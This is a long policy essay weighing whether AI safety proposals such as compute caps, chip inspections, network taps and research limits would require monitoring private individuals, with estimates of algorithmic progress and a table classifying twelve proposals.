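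The taps need not pass readable text to the government, though the objection assumes they would. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that compute only hashes, short codes that identify data without revealing it. But an auditor could later demand some of the original data for a check in a secure facility, so in the version *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes, the data center has to store the original text. A design that hides conversations from the inspector can therefore conflict with zero data retention, which may be why the plan allows so little of it.

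China and the United States would both have strong reasons to insist on a design of this kind, because neither wants the other's auditors to read its companies' secrets. The design would protect people in each country from the other country's government. It would do much less to protect them from their own government, which could order the data center to hand over the stored text.

### What the plan's defenders offer

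The plan's author gave two main replies. One was that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because a race to superintelligence would leave advanced AI in the hands of fewer companies and countries, and the public would know less about how they used it. The author made an exception for Plan S, a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. That seems right for users, since a world with less AI would have less inference to read. But a lasting shutdown would also need limits on research, and those would require governments to watch researchers.

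In the other reply, the author concedes more, writing that Plan A would still work acceptably without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of inference under zero data retention. If so, the provisions that most alarm civil libertarians aren't essential to the plan, and civil libertarians could reasonably ask for those provisions to be removed before supporting it. Keeping open models legal would be particularly valuable because people could then run a model that the taps don't reach.

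A commenter in the same discussion doubted that a better text would help. The commenter argued that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a near-identical version that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that governments would choose that version. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since democracies do pass laws that limit their own officials. But while China would object at once if America dropped the chip inspections, it would have no reason to complain if America dropped zero data retention. Americans would have to rely on their own courts and voters to defend that rule.

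### The constitutional objection

Ramez Naam thinks Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but in an exchange quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and says much of the twentieth century followed this pattern. He wants AI safety measures to preserve a private, decentralized society in which companies and governments check one another.

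The Fourth Amendment has little bearing on most of the chip rules. American courts have long made it easier for officials to inspect businesses than homes. An inspector can usually get a warrant by showing that a business falls under a regular inspection program, without suspecting it of a crime. In a few heavily regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, inspectors don't need a warrant. Customer lists have some protection. In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, with no chance to object first.

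Government access to inference, including people's conversations with AI systems, would be much harder to defend in court. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from their phone company, even though the company already has it. A year of conversations with an AI system can reveal more than a year of movements. The court hasn't decided a case about chatbots, but a system that gave officials everyone's conversations without a warrant would face a strong challenge. An agreement with China wouldn't change this, because a treaty can't override the Bill of Rights.

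Naam's First Amendment objection applies mainly to open weights and research. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech, though it said the government might still have good reasons to regulate it. It is unclear whether a model's weights are also protected. Plan A would have a better chance in court if it limited large training runs than if it forbade people to publish the results. Its requirement that companies publish their research could also be challenged, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. MIRI's research ban would probably be the hardest to defend, because it would forbid people to pursue and share ideas.

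Mowshowitz adds to Alexander's drug-factory comparison, arguing that income-tax reporting, the war on drugs and the Covid lockdowns violated the spirit of the same amendments far more. He also acknowledges the obvious dangers of a larger and more centralized government under Plan A. Their comparisons work well for the registration of factories, chip buyers and data centers, but not for the inference rules, because an inspector at a drug factory learns nothing about what patients tell their doctors.

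A government could adopt the chip rules without the inference rules. It would then know how many chips a company had and where they were, and it could stop them from running, but it would have much less evidence of whether they were answering users or training a forbidden model. That might be enough to enforce a limit on the total number of chips. But Plan A and MIRI's treaty both allow large data centers to keep running existing models, so their inspectors would also need a way to tell what the chips were doing.

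## Will computing thresholds fall until they reach ordinary users?

Limits on training compute indirectly restrict what AI models can do. They work only while dangerous abilities require a lot of computing power, and the amount required falls every year. Critics conclude that the limits will have to be lowered until they cover people's own computers.

Suppose a government wants to keep one ability, such as expert help with making a pathogen, out of general reach, and training a model with this ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. A few years later, better methods have reduced this to 10²⁴. A limit of 10²⁶ no longer stops anyone from building the model, so the government has to lower it and inspect smaller groups of chips. If methods keep improving, it eventually has to inspect gaming computers.

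Some safety advocates say much the same. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that the threshold "must be lowered" once developers can train dangerous models with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored computing power "needs to expand (or begin large)". But Barnett, who works at MIRI, doesn't suggest inspecting every gaming card. He expects compute rules to become infeasible if a single card is ever enough to train a dangerous model. The critics must therefore also assume that governments would keep lowering the threshold to that point instead of giving up.

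### How long it might take

A good gaming card can sustain about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over a year, that comes to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 30,000 times less than 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until one card could train the model in a year is:

years = log(30,000) ÷ log(*r*)

Estimates of *r* range from 3 to 60. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which covered models from 2012 to 2023, put it at 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put it at 6. Epoch AI's informal essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10. The highest figures, 16 to 60, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), whose overall estimate for the following year was 20.

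| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute (*r*) | Range given for *r* | Years until one card is enough | Years at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 9 | 25 to 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 6 | Never to 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 4.5 | 15 to 2.6 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 | 4 to 2.5 | 15 to 2 |

The last column makes it hard to rely on any of these dates. It also adds pressure to act early, because a cautious regulator will plan for the fast end of the range. Barnett similarly recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late.

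### Why the estimates disagree

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). They found that Δ*b* was about 0.297 and *k* about 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6 per year. But they estimated *k* from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

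MIRI used a more direct method. For each of several scores, it found the least compute anyone had used to reach that score and measured how fast this minimum fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took as a sign that the method was unreliable. But the commenter also thought 3-fold was too low, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year, not far from the author's figure of 20.

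MIRI was measuring how little compute later developers need to match an ability that somebody already has. That is the right thing to measure here, but it includes distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If a global limit worked, nobody would have trained the dangerous large model, so developers couldn't distill it. The fastest rates therefore probably overstate how quickly an effective limit would stop working.

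### What the calculation leaves out

A gaming card may not have enough memory to train a large model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly 70 cards. Developers can move some of the data to slower memory, but this slows training. It is also unclear whether a model small enough for one card could ever match today's best.

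Data is another obstacle. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress may come from better training data, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on it. Hobbyists can't afford that, though they could use data that others publish.

Better methods may also help small machines less than large ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues accept that compute requirements may fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, which is close to what one gaming card can do in a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so people with gaming cards would probably have to wait for someone else to make such advances.

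Better hardware, on the other hand, shortens the wait. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, which would cut the nine years in the first row of the table to about seven. Having ten cards would cut the wait by about two more years.

Better hardware is also the only thing that could bring ordinary users under a threshold that hasn't been lowered. California and New York fixed the thresholds in their laws at 10²⁶ FLOP, so better methods let more dangerous models escape those laws without bringing any new people under them. If gaming cards improve 1.4-fold a year, it would be about 30 years before one could reach that threshold. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would monitor training runs starting at 10²² FLOP, which four gaming cards could already pass in under ten months.

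MIRI's estimate also leaves out the computing needed to run the model. Many recent models give better answers if they compute for longer. A home computer might be able to train a model but run it too slowly for a large project.

Running a model still usually takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. So if someone stole or published a dangerous model's weights, governments that wanted to contain it could face immediate pressure to police small machines, years before anyone could train such a model at home.

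### Training on many small machines

A developer could also try to avoid a limit on large clusters by linking small ones. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralized training, in which members of a community contribute their machines. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralized run so far was about a thousandth of frontier scale. If better methods cut compute needs by a factor of 3 to 6 each year, volunteers might match today's frontier models in about four to six years, provided their slower connections didn't waste too much of the computing power.

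MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that one of its researchers, Robi Rahman, found in a simulation that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed threshold on hardware too small to trigger monitoring. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP would take just under $4 billion worth of hardware. Only a government or a very rich company could do this, but the countermeasures could affect many more people.

MIRI has already responded by widening its draft treaty's registration rule to count chips' memory as well as their speed, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Barnett lists further options, including a lower size limit for unmonitored clusters, searches by intelligence agencies, and having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers. The last would be surveillance of the public, since a provider can't pick out a training run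 without examining other customers' traffic patterns. Barnett isn't recommending it for now, but his list supports the critics' prediction that compute rules would become more intrusive as technology improved.

He does recommend that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent chips in the cloud. This would affect universities and some hobbyists even if no threshold changed, but it would not affect people who buy gaming cards.

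Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 400 to 800 million phones and computers. Better methods would also reduce that number. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year, training a model with the same abilities would take between half a million and a million devices after six years. At 6 times a year, it would take fewer than 20,000. Criminals have assembled networks of hacked computers larger than that, although home internet connections would make training across them very slow.

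### Restricting research

Governments could try to slow the improvement in methods. If they reduced *r* from 3 to 1.2, a gaming card would take more than fifty years to catch up instead of nine. Barnett thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Limits on compute alone would not be enough, because *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight ones would dramatically slow the discovery of new methods.

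Enforcing limits on research means watching researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how countries that distrust each other could check compliance. According to MIRI's summary, the options include international search warrants and reviews of training code, and software could do much of the reviewing and pass only suspicious cases to a person. Barnett admits that tracking researchers would be far less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves.

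This would protect gamers but take away some of AI researchers' freedom to publish. In the United States, it would also face the First Amendment problems described in the previous section. Plan A's requirement that companies publish their research would instead bring the date in the table closer.

### Buying time for defenses

A government could instead accept that its limit will eventually fail and use the time until then to prepare. The essay *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to police. If legislators specified that point in advance, the rule could expire when it was reached rather than expand.

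The time available may be shorter than the table suggests, because small clusters will catch up before gaming cards do. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered, can perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at full speed. That is 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap would close in about five years if it shrank by a factor of 3 each year, or in about three years if it shrank by a factor of 6. Vaccines, better protective equipment and more secure software would have to be ready by then.

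If they weren't, officials would have a strong reason to extend the rule to smaller machines, and public fear might make that easy. An expiry date in the statute would at least force a vote. This approach therefore avoids that expansion only if legislators are willing to let the rule lapse while the danger remains.

### Letting the limit rise

The most reliable way to keep the rules from reaching ordinary users is to raise the computing threshold as the best models and home computers improve. The Linux user who objected to altered chips in the comments on Astral Codex Ten would accept rules that applied only to hardware too powerful to run from a normal 120-volt outlet and that changed as technology advanced. Such an outlet can supply about three gaming cards.

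In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 was fast enough to fall under American export limits on powerful computers. The government raised the limits several times around then, after lobbying by computer makers, and did not treat home computers as weapons. This is evidence that compute limits don't have to keep tightening, although officials then weren't worried that one home computer could cause a catastrophe.

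The drawback is that the government stops trying to keep any particular ability out of reach. If a model trained today could help someone make a pathogen, an equally capable model trained at home in 2035 could too. Another reader of Alexander's argued that home-trained models would matter little because those in data centers would be so much stronger. That is plausible for hacking, where a stronger model can find and fix flaws before a weaker one exploits them. But a better model in a data center doesn't make a pathogen less deadly unless someone has used that model to develop and distribute a vaccine.

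Even the performance gap between large and small developers' models might not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes that leading developers increase their spending on compute about 3.6-fold a year. But because each increase improves performance less than the last, the paper predicts that developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually catch up. If that happened, ordinary users would still fall below a rising limit, but the largest developers would be under stricter rules than people whose models were almost as capable.

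## Can compliance be checked without exposing private data?

The simplest way to find out whether a data center is training a forbidden model is to read what its chips are processing, which is what critics fear. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check what a data center is training without reading its data. Most of their designs give the inspector only hashes (short identifying codes) of the data, which stays with the data center's operator. Any change to the data would change its hash, so the operator can't substitute harmless data later.

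### The design from 2023

Much of this work builds on a proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's firmware would copy whatever part of the model is in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and keep a hash of the copy. The owner would also keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, but would give the inspector only hashes of this record.

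The inspector would later pick some chips at random, look for signs of tampering, and ask the owner to account for the snapshots. The owner would load the matching record into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster would repeat a few short stretches of the training to confirm that the record was genuine, test whether the run had broken any rules, and report only the result to the inspector.

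Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch large training runs in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, or 2 percent of the total. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

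He acknowledged that nobody had a proven way to detect a faked training record, and that researchers had already fooled the existing methods. Repeating a calculation on AI chips gives slightly different results each time, so the check has to accept near matches. The firmware would need to find the model in the chip's memory and distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until it could, the rules would have to let owners exempt some of their chips.

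The memory problem also affects privacy, because a chip that is answering users holds their conversations in memory beside the model, and a snapshot of the wrong region would store them. Shavit called extending the system to personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

### What each method records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, three technical and three that depend on people. Each could in principle work without the others. The layers are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so they would not apply to someone renting a few. The table lists rerunning separately from sensors, although the paper combines them.

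| Method | Raw data | Who could read them | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements from the chip | Hashes of the model, code and data | Inspector sees hashes; operator keeps the originals | Encryption, unless someone extracts the chip's keys |
| Network taps | Headers and hashes; full messages in the operator's storage | Inspector reads headers; operator can read everything | The tap passes on no message contents |
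| Power and other sensors | Electricity use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Inspector | Sensors don't record text |
| Rerunning a sample | Complete inputs and outputs of the sampled work | Operator, and software in a sealed facility | Physical isolation and a cap on what leaves |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Inspector | Agreed limits on the subjects discussed |
| Intelligence agencies | Whatever they intercept | The agency | None from the agreement |

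Signed statements rely on two security features. Secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, and Confidential Computing lets it process data while hiding it from the other people involved. A chip with both could sign a certificate that a particular model had produced a particular answer. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

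Today's chips probably couldn't resist tampering by a government that had them in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Replacing 4 million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But a compromised chip would mainly help the operator lie to the inspector, who would still receive only hashes. The loss of privacy would fall on cloud customers who rely on the same features to hide their data from the operator.

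Network taps avoid this weakness because they are separate devices. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a 2026 research note by nacicankaya, describes a tap that records only each message's header and a hash of its contents. The operator can attach its own tap to the inspector's to confirm that nothing else is leaving the building.

A tap like this still exposes message headers, which show when a message passed and between which network addresses. These could include users' own addresses unless the company's servers relay the traffic. A hash also protects short messages poorly, since someone could hash likely guesses and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each message before hashing would prevent that.

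nacicankaya estimates that tapping the connections between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data center. Tapping the much heavier traffic between its chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million for the first and $20 million to $150 million for the second. The strongest taps would also require chip companies to redesign some of their networking hardware. And taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, which could make the data center less secure.

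Sensors are much better for privacy. If a data center uses far more electricity than its declared work requires, an inspector has reason to ask questions and doesn't need to read anyone's text to find that out. But the measurements are imprecise, so a small secret project could fall within the margin of error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training.

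The same report gives a more hopeful assessment of limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of, say, 128 chips. At 10 megabytes a second, a 1,000-word answer, which is only a few kilobytes, would get out almost instantly. But chips training a model together must keep exchanging updates, and one update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. Enforcing the limit wouldn't require anyone to inspect code or conversations. However, developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller updates, which threatens this approach as well as limits on large clusters.

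Rerunning recorded work gives the inspector the best evidence, but it needs the original data, which may include users' conversations. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector supply the computers and the operator control the room around them. The operator could block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit the data that leaves, perhaps to a single yes or no. The protection is weaker if human auditors need to see intermediate results. AI auditors could do the same work and then have their memories erased, but in 2025 it was unclear when they would be reliable enough.

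The verification layers that depend on people expose employees more than users. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet about a forbidden project. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Spying by intelligence agencies is the least private option, although they already spy on rival countries without an AI agreement.

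### Why inspectors needn't read everything

If a fraction *f* of a data center's jobs is forbidden and an inspector checks *k* jobs chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one forbidden job is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, because each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a permitted job. If 1 percent of the jobs are forbidden, checking 100 gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and checking 459 gives a 99 percent chance.

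| Share of jobs that are forbidden | Jobs to check for a 99% chance | Share of 10 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 459 | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 0.05% |
| 0.001% | About 460,000 | 4.6% |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on how common violations are and hardly at all on the size of the data center. An operator could label a huge training run as one job, so inspectors would do better to sample hours of chip time rather than jobs. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Even at full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 28 million of them, or 3.2 percent. Sampling 143 chip-hours would give inspectors a 99 percent chance of finding part of the run.

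Very few users would have a conversation in that sample. Someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year, each handled by one chip, would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance that any of them was included. Even if one was, it would go to software in a sealed room.

The calculation assumes that the operator hands over its hashes before it knows which hours the inspector will choose. It also assumes that the operator has declared all its work, so inspectors would also want taps or sensors to detect undeclared work. Finally, it assumes that the check detects forbidden training in any sample that contains it. If the check does so only half the time, the inspector needs about twice as many samples.

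Sampling is a poor way to find anything rare. An inspector would have to check 9.9 million of 10 million jobs to have a 99 percent chance of finding a single forbidden one. So sampling could help enforce a ban on large training runs, but not a ban on asking an AI how to make a pathogen. Software would have to examine every conversation to enforce the second ban.

### How much of this exists

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need purpose-built equipment in their data centers and at least one data center that both sides had verified. The estimate is based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large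 models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise found in November 2024 that most methods needed years of research, but that physical inspections could begin immediately and limits on data flow would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. Engineers would probably need less than two years to design and test one version of the separate guard processor proposed for AI chips, and could then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but that governments will probably be able to evade the technical layers until there is much more research. Funders granted only $4.1 million for research on guard processors in 2024 and expected to provide another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Plan A's forecast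 that its monitoring equipment would take a year or two looks optimistic next to these estimates.

So far, people have demonstrated parts of the system but not the whole. The German stock exchange already uses programmable network taps, and such devices can handle 800 gigabits a second. But in April 2026, nacicankaya still listed a first demonstration in an AI data center as future work. Plan A would also have operators regularly erase the memory of their machines, so nobody could gradually train a model on them. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, erasing one rack of machines took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Shavit considered repeating calculations exactly to be a problem, but the AI company Thinking Machines reports that doing so slows its training by only 5 percent.

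These delays matter for privacy because inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. A government that signed an agreement next year could send people into data centers to count chips and install cameras, but it could not yet offer the sealed checks that make the later designs attractive. So critics are right to judge a proposal by the equipment that would be available when it took effect.

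### What the home government could still read

Hashes and sealed rooms protect a data center's operator from its inspectors, but they don't protect users from their own government. As with Plan A's taps, an American operator would still have to keep its users' text for possible checks, and American officials could demand it.

Sampling doesn't solve this problem. The inspector may look at only 143 chip-hours, but the operator can't know in advance which ones, so it has to store records of all 876 million. This could create a large archive for the domestic government, even if the system reveals almost nothing to a foreign one. Baker and colleagues do want to protect individuals' privacy, and they warn that verification could centralize information and power, but most of their safeguards guard against an outside inspector.

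If a government uses the same methods to check its own companies, hashes limit what its inspectors see during a routine visit, but they don't stop another agency from obtaining the original text with a subpoena or secret order.

If inspectors drew their sample every month, the operator could delete everything else soon afterward, leaving about a month of conversations for officials to demand instead of several years' worth. The operator could also encrypt the records with a key held by a court or another independent body. Neither measure would help if the government ordered the operator to copy the text before deleting or encrypting it.

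Power sensors and limits on data flow avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to store conversations. A country that wanted to protect its citizens from its own officials could rely mainly on those two methods, though it would miss some forbidden training.

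## Which safety proposals require monitoring individuals?

One government could enforce a limit on AI training by measuring how much electricity data centers use, while another enforced the same limit by storing everyone's conversations with AI. So the name of a proposal isn't enough to tell whether it would monitor people. Five questions about its details usually are:

1. Whom do officials or companies observe?
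2. What do they record?
3. Who can read the records?
4. How large must a customer, a computer or a training run be before the duty applies?
5. Could officials enforce the rule without ever identifying a private person?

A private person here is someone acting for themselves, such as a student who rents a chip. A factory manager who meets an inspector doesn't count, because the inspector identifies the manager only as a company's representative. The last question matters most because officials can break a promise not to keep or read certain records, but if a rule works without anyone's name, they have no excuse under that rule to ask for one.

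The table applies these questions to twelve kinds of proposal. "Organizations" in the last column means that the proposal monitors only organizations.

| Proposal | Who is observed, and what is recorded | Who can read it | Where the duty starts | Enforceable with no private person identified? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and audit laws | Frontier developers: safety plans and incidents | State agencies, auditors, partly the public | 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York, 10²⁵ in the EU | Yes | Organizations: reports concern models and incidents |
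| Developer licensing | Frontier developers: tests and safeguards | Licensing agency | Models like GPT-4 in the 2023 Senate framework | Yes | Organizations: very few companies can afford the training |
| Location checks on exported chips | Chip owners abroad: which chip, and roughly where | The company, and the Commerce Department on request | One data-center chip | Yes | Organizations: companies own nearly all these chips |
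| Remote halting | Chip owners: at most, how much they compute | Whoever holds the key | One AI chip | Yes | Organizations: the key holder needs the chip's identity, not the user's |
| KYC for chip buyers | Buyers: identity, owners, purpose | Seller and Commerce | Often a single shipment | Mostly | Depends on design: some rules also ask who owns the buyer or rents its chips |
| KYC for cloud renters | Renters: identity, payment, purpose | Cloud provider, and government on request | From any rental at all to 10²⁶ FLOP | Only with a high threshold | Depends on design: the threshold decides whether students count |
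| Prompt monitoring | Users: what they write | AI company, sometimes police and courts | One message | Yes to block an answer, no to ban or report a user | Individuals: software examines each person's words |
| Ban on producing open-weight models | Large developers: training runs and releases | Inspectors | A large training run | Yes | Organizations: few companies train such models |
| Ban on possessing them | Anyone with a computer: stored files | Police | One file | No | Individuals: the copies are on private machines |
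| Global compute cap | Data centers: chips, power, perhaps users' text | Inspectors and the home government | More than 16 H100s in MIRI's treaty | Yes, if it limits only training | Depends on design: some versions store conversations |
| Limits on research | Researchers: plans, code, sometimes communications | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | One person with a laptop | No | Individuals: the forbidden thing is what someone works on |
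| Freedom tag | Everyone: constant video and sound | Software and "freedom officers" | One person | No | Individuals: it watches everybody by design |

Of the four proposals that monitor individuals, only prompt monitoring is common today, and companies do most of it by choice. Bostrom described the freedom tag without recommending it. Even people who want very strict limits on AI have not proposed a ban on possessing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts between 50 and 100 existing models above its proposed treaty's training limit. It concedes that nobody could stop people from using the ones whose weights are already public. The treaty would instead forbid further training of these models with more than 10²³ FLOP, an amount of compute that costs about $70,000 at $2.50 per H100-hour.

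Licensing affects only organizations because frontier training is too expensive for individuals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a training run in 2030 could take 10²⁹ FLOP and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which no university, open-source group or start-up could raise.

A rule that monitors only organizations can still harm people, for example when the organization is a newspaper or a political party. In 1958, the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group, because members whose names came out had lost jobs and received threats. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that nearly every part of life now depends on computing, so records of it can expose private matters. The five questions also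 don't measure power. A remote halt records almost nothing, but whoever controls it could shut a company down.

### Renting chips by the hour

Whether a cloud rule affects students depends mostly on what information it is meant to collect. A rule about large training runs requires knowing how much computing a customer uses, which the provider already measures for billing. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, write that data center operators can also see which chips a customer uses, when, and how much internet traffic passes through them. Chips running a model for users need constant traffic, while chips training a model usually read data stored nearby. A provider could use this information to identify the few accounts that might be training a large model and ask only those customers for their names.

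A rule about nationality or ownership requires the provider to question everyone to find out who is foreign. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers, the November 2026 rule on remote access and the June letter about Claude Fable 5 all had this problem.

The worry about dangerous training runs is easier to address without identifying small customers than the worry about China is. But if one rule serves both purposes, the provider has to ask for identification from every customer covered by the more intrusive one.

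### Limits on training and limits on use

Inspectors can enforce a global cap on training compute without knowing users' names, but enforcing limits on what people use models for requires examining what they write. Scher and colleagues focus their treaty on training and want it in place early. They argue that once someone has trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures.

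A limit on training can expose the private data of people who never use the model. Under the treaty, anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the training data. The drafters expect some of this data to include health records and banking information. Access would be logged, and inspectors couldn't take data away. But a run of 10²² FLOP costs only about $7,000, so a hospital training a model on its patients' scans could exceed the threshold and might have to show the scans to inspectors from the United States and China. The treaty allows easier approval for medical technology but doesn't clearly exempt such projects from showing their data.

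Taps will soon raise practical privacy questions. nacicankaya recommends starting trials on inference-only equipment, so the first taps in AI data centers may well handle users' conversations. Engineers would then have to decide what a tap discloses before anyone had tested one on training equipment.

### Scientists who need no data center

Limits on research could not exempt individuals by setting a size threshold. According to Scher, developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The computing came to roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which costs about $700. MIRI's treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, so inspectors who only counted chips would miss this work and would have to monitor people to find it.

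Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, and about a dozen would observe or question particular people. Officials could interview researchers, give them lie-detector tests, put monitoring software on their work computers or try to recruit them into fake secret projects. The other methods include rewards for whistleblowers and checks on chip factories. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, or tens of millions if every software engineer is included, so the definition of a researcher would matter as much as any compute threshold.

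Scher guesses that if this research became a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If 30,000 people do such research now and their number fell in proportion to the effort, 300 to 3,000 would carry on. Officials wouldn't know which ones, so they would have a reason to watch all 30,000. Lie detectors wouldn't help much in identifying them. Scher notes that scientists haven't established that the tests work for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt an investigation. If a test wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest researchers, almost 3,000 innocent people would come under suspicion.

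A government could monitor only large AI companies. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests similar auditors for AI developers, along with software that reads a company's code and reports only violations. Employees would lose some privacy at work but would not be monitored outside it. This approach would miss an academic working alone or a secret government project.

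Scher also proposes safeguards for the more intrusive methods, such as having a researcher's own country oversee interviews and an international judge approve searches. He warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

If AI systems come to do most AI research, officials could monitor those systems instead of human researchers, which Scher thinks would raise fewer objections. But one of his methods is to run classifiers on all inference, including users' prompts, to find anyone using AI for forbidden research. A limit that first applied to tens of thousands of scientists would then involve examining every user's prompts. The classifiers would presumably raise false alarms, as those in today's chatbots do.

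### When companies have to watch their users

A law that applies only to companies can still require them to monitor the public if they need information about their users to prove that they complied. A developer can prove that it published a safety plan by producing the plan, but it needs to know every user's nationality to prove that no foreigner used its model.

A company may also watch its users because it has a duty to detect incidents, faces one-sided penalties like those that banks face, or has been informally threatened with having a product blocked. Legislators could prevent much of this by stating in the law that a company may comply without identifying its users or keeping their conversations. Such a clause would work for most duties in California's and New York's laws, but not for a duty to report people who threaten violence, because the police need their names.

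### The guardrails proposed in 2024
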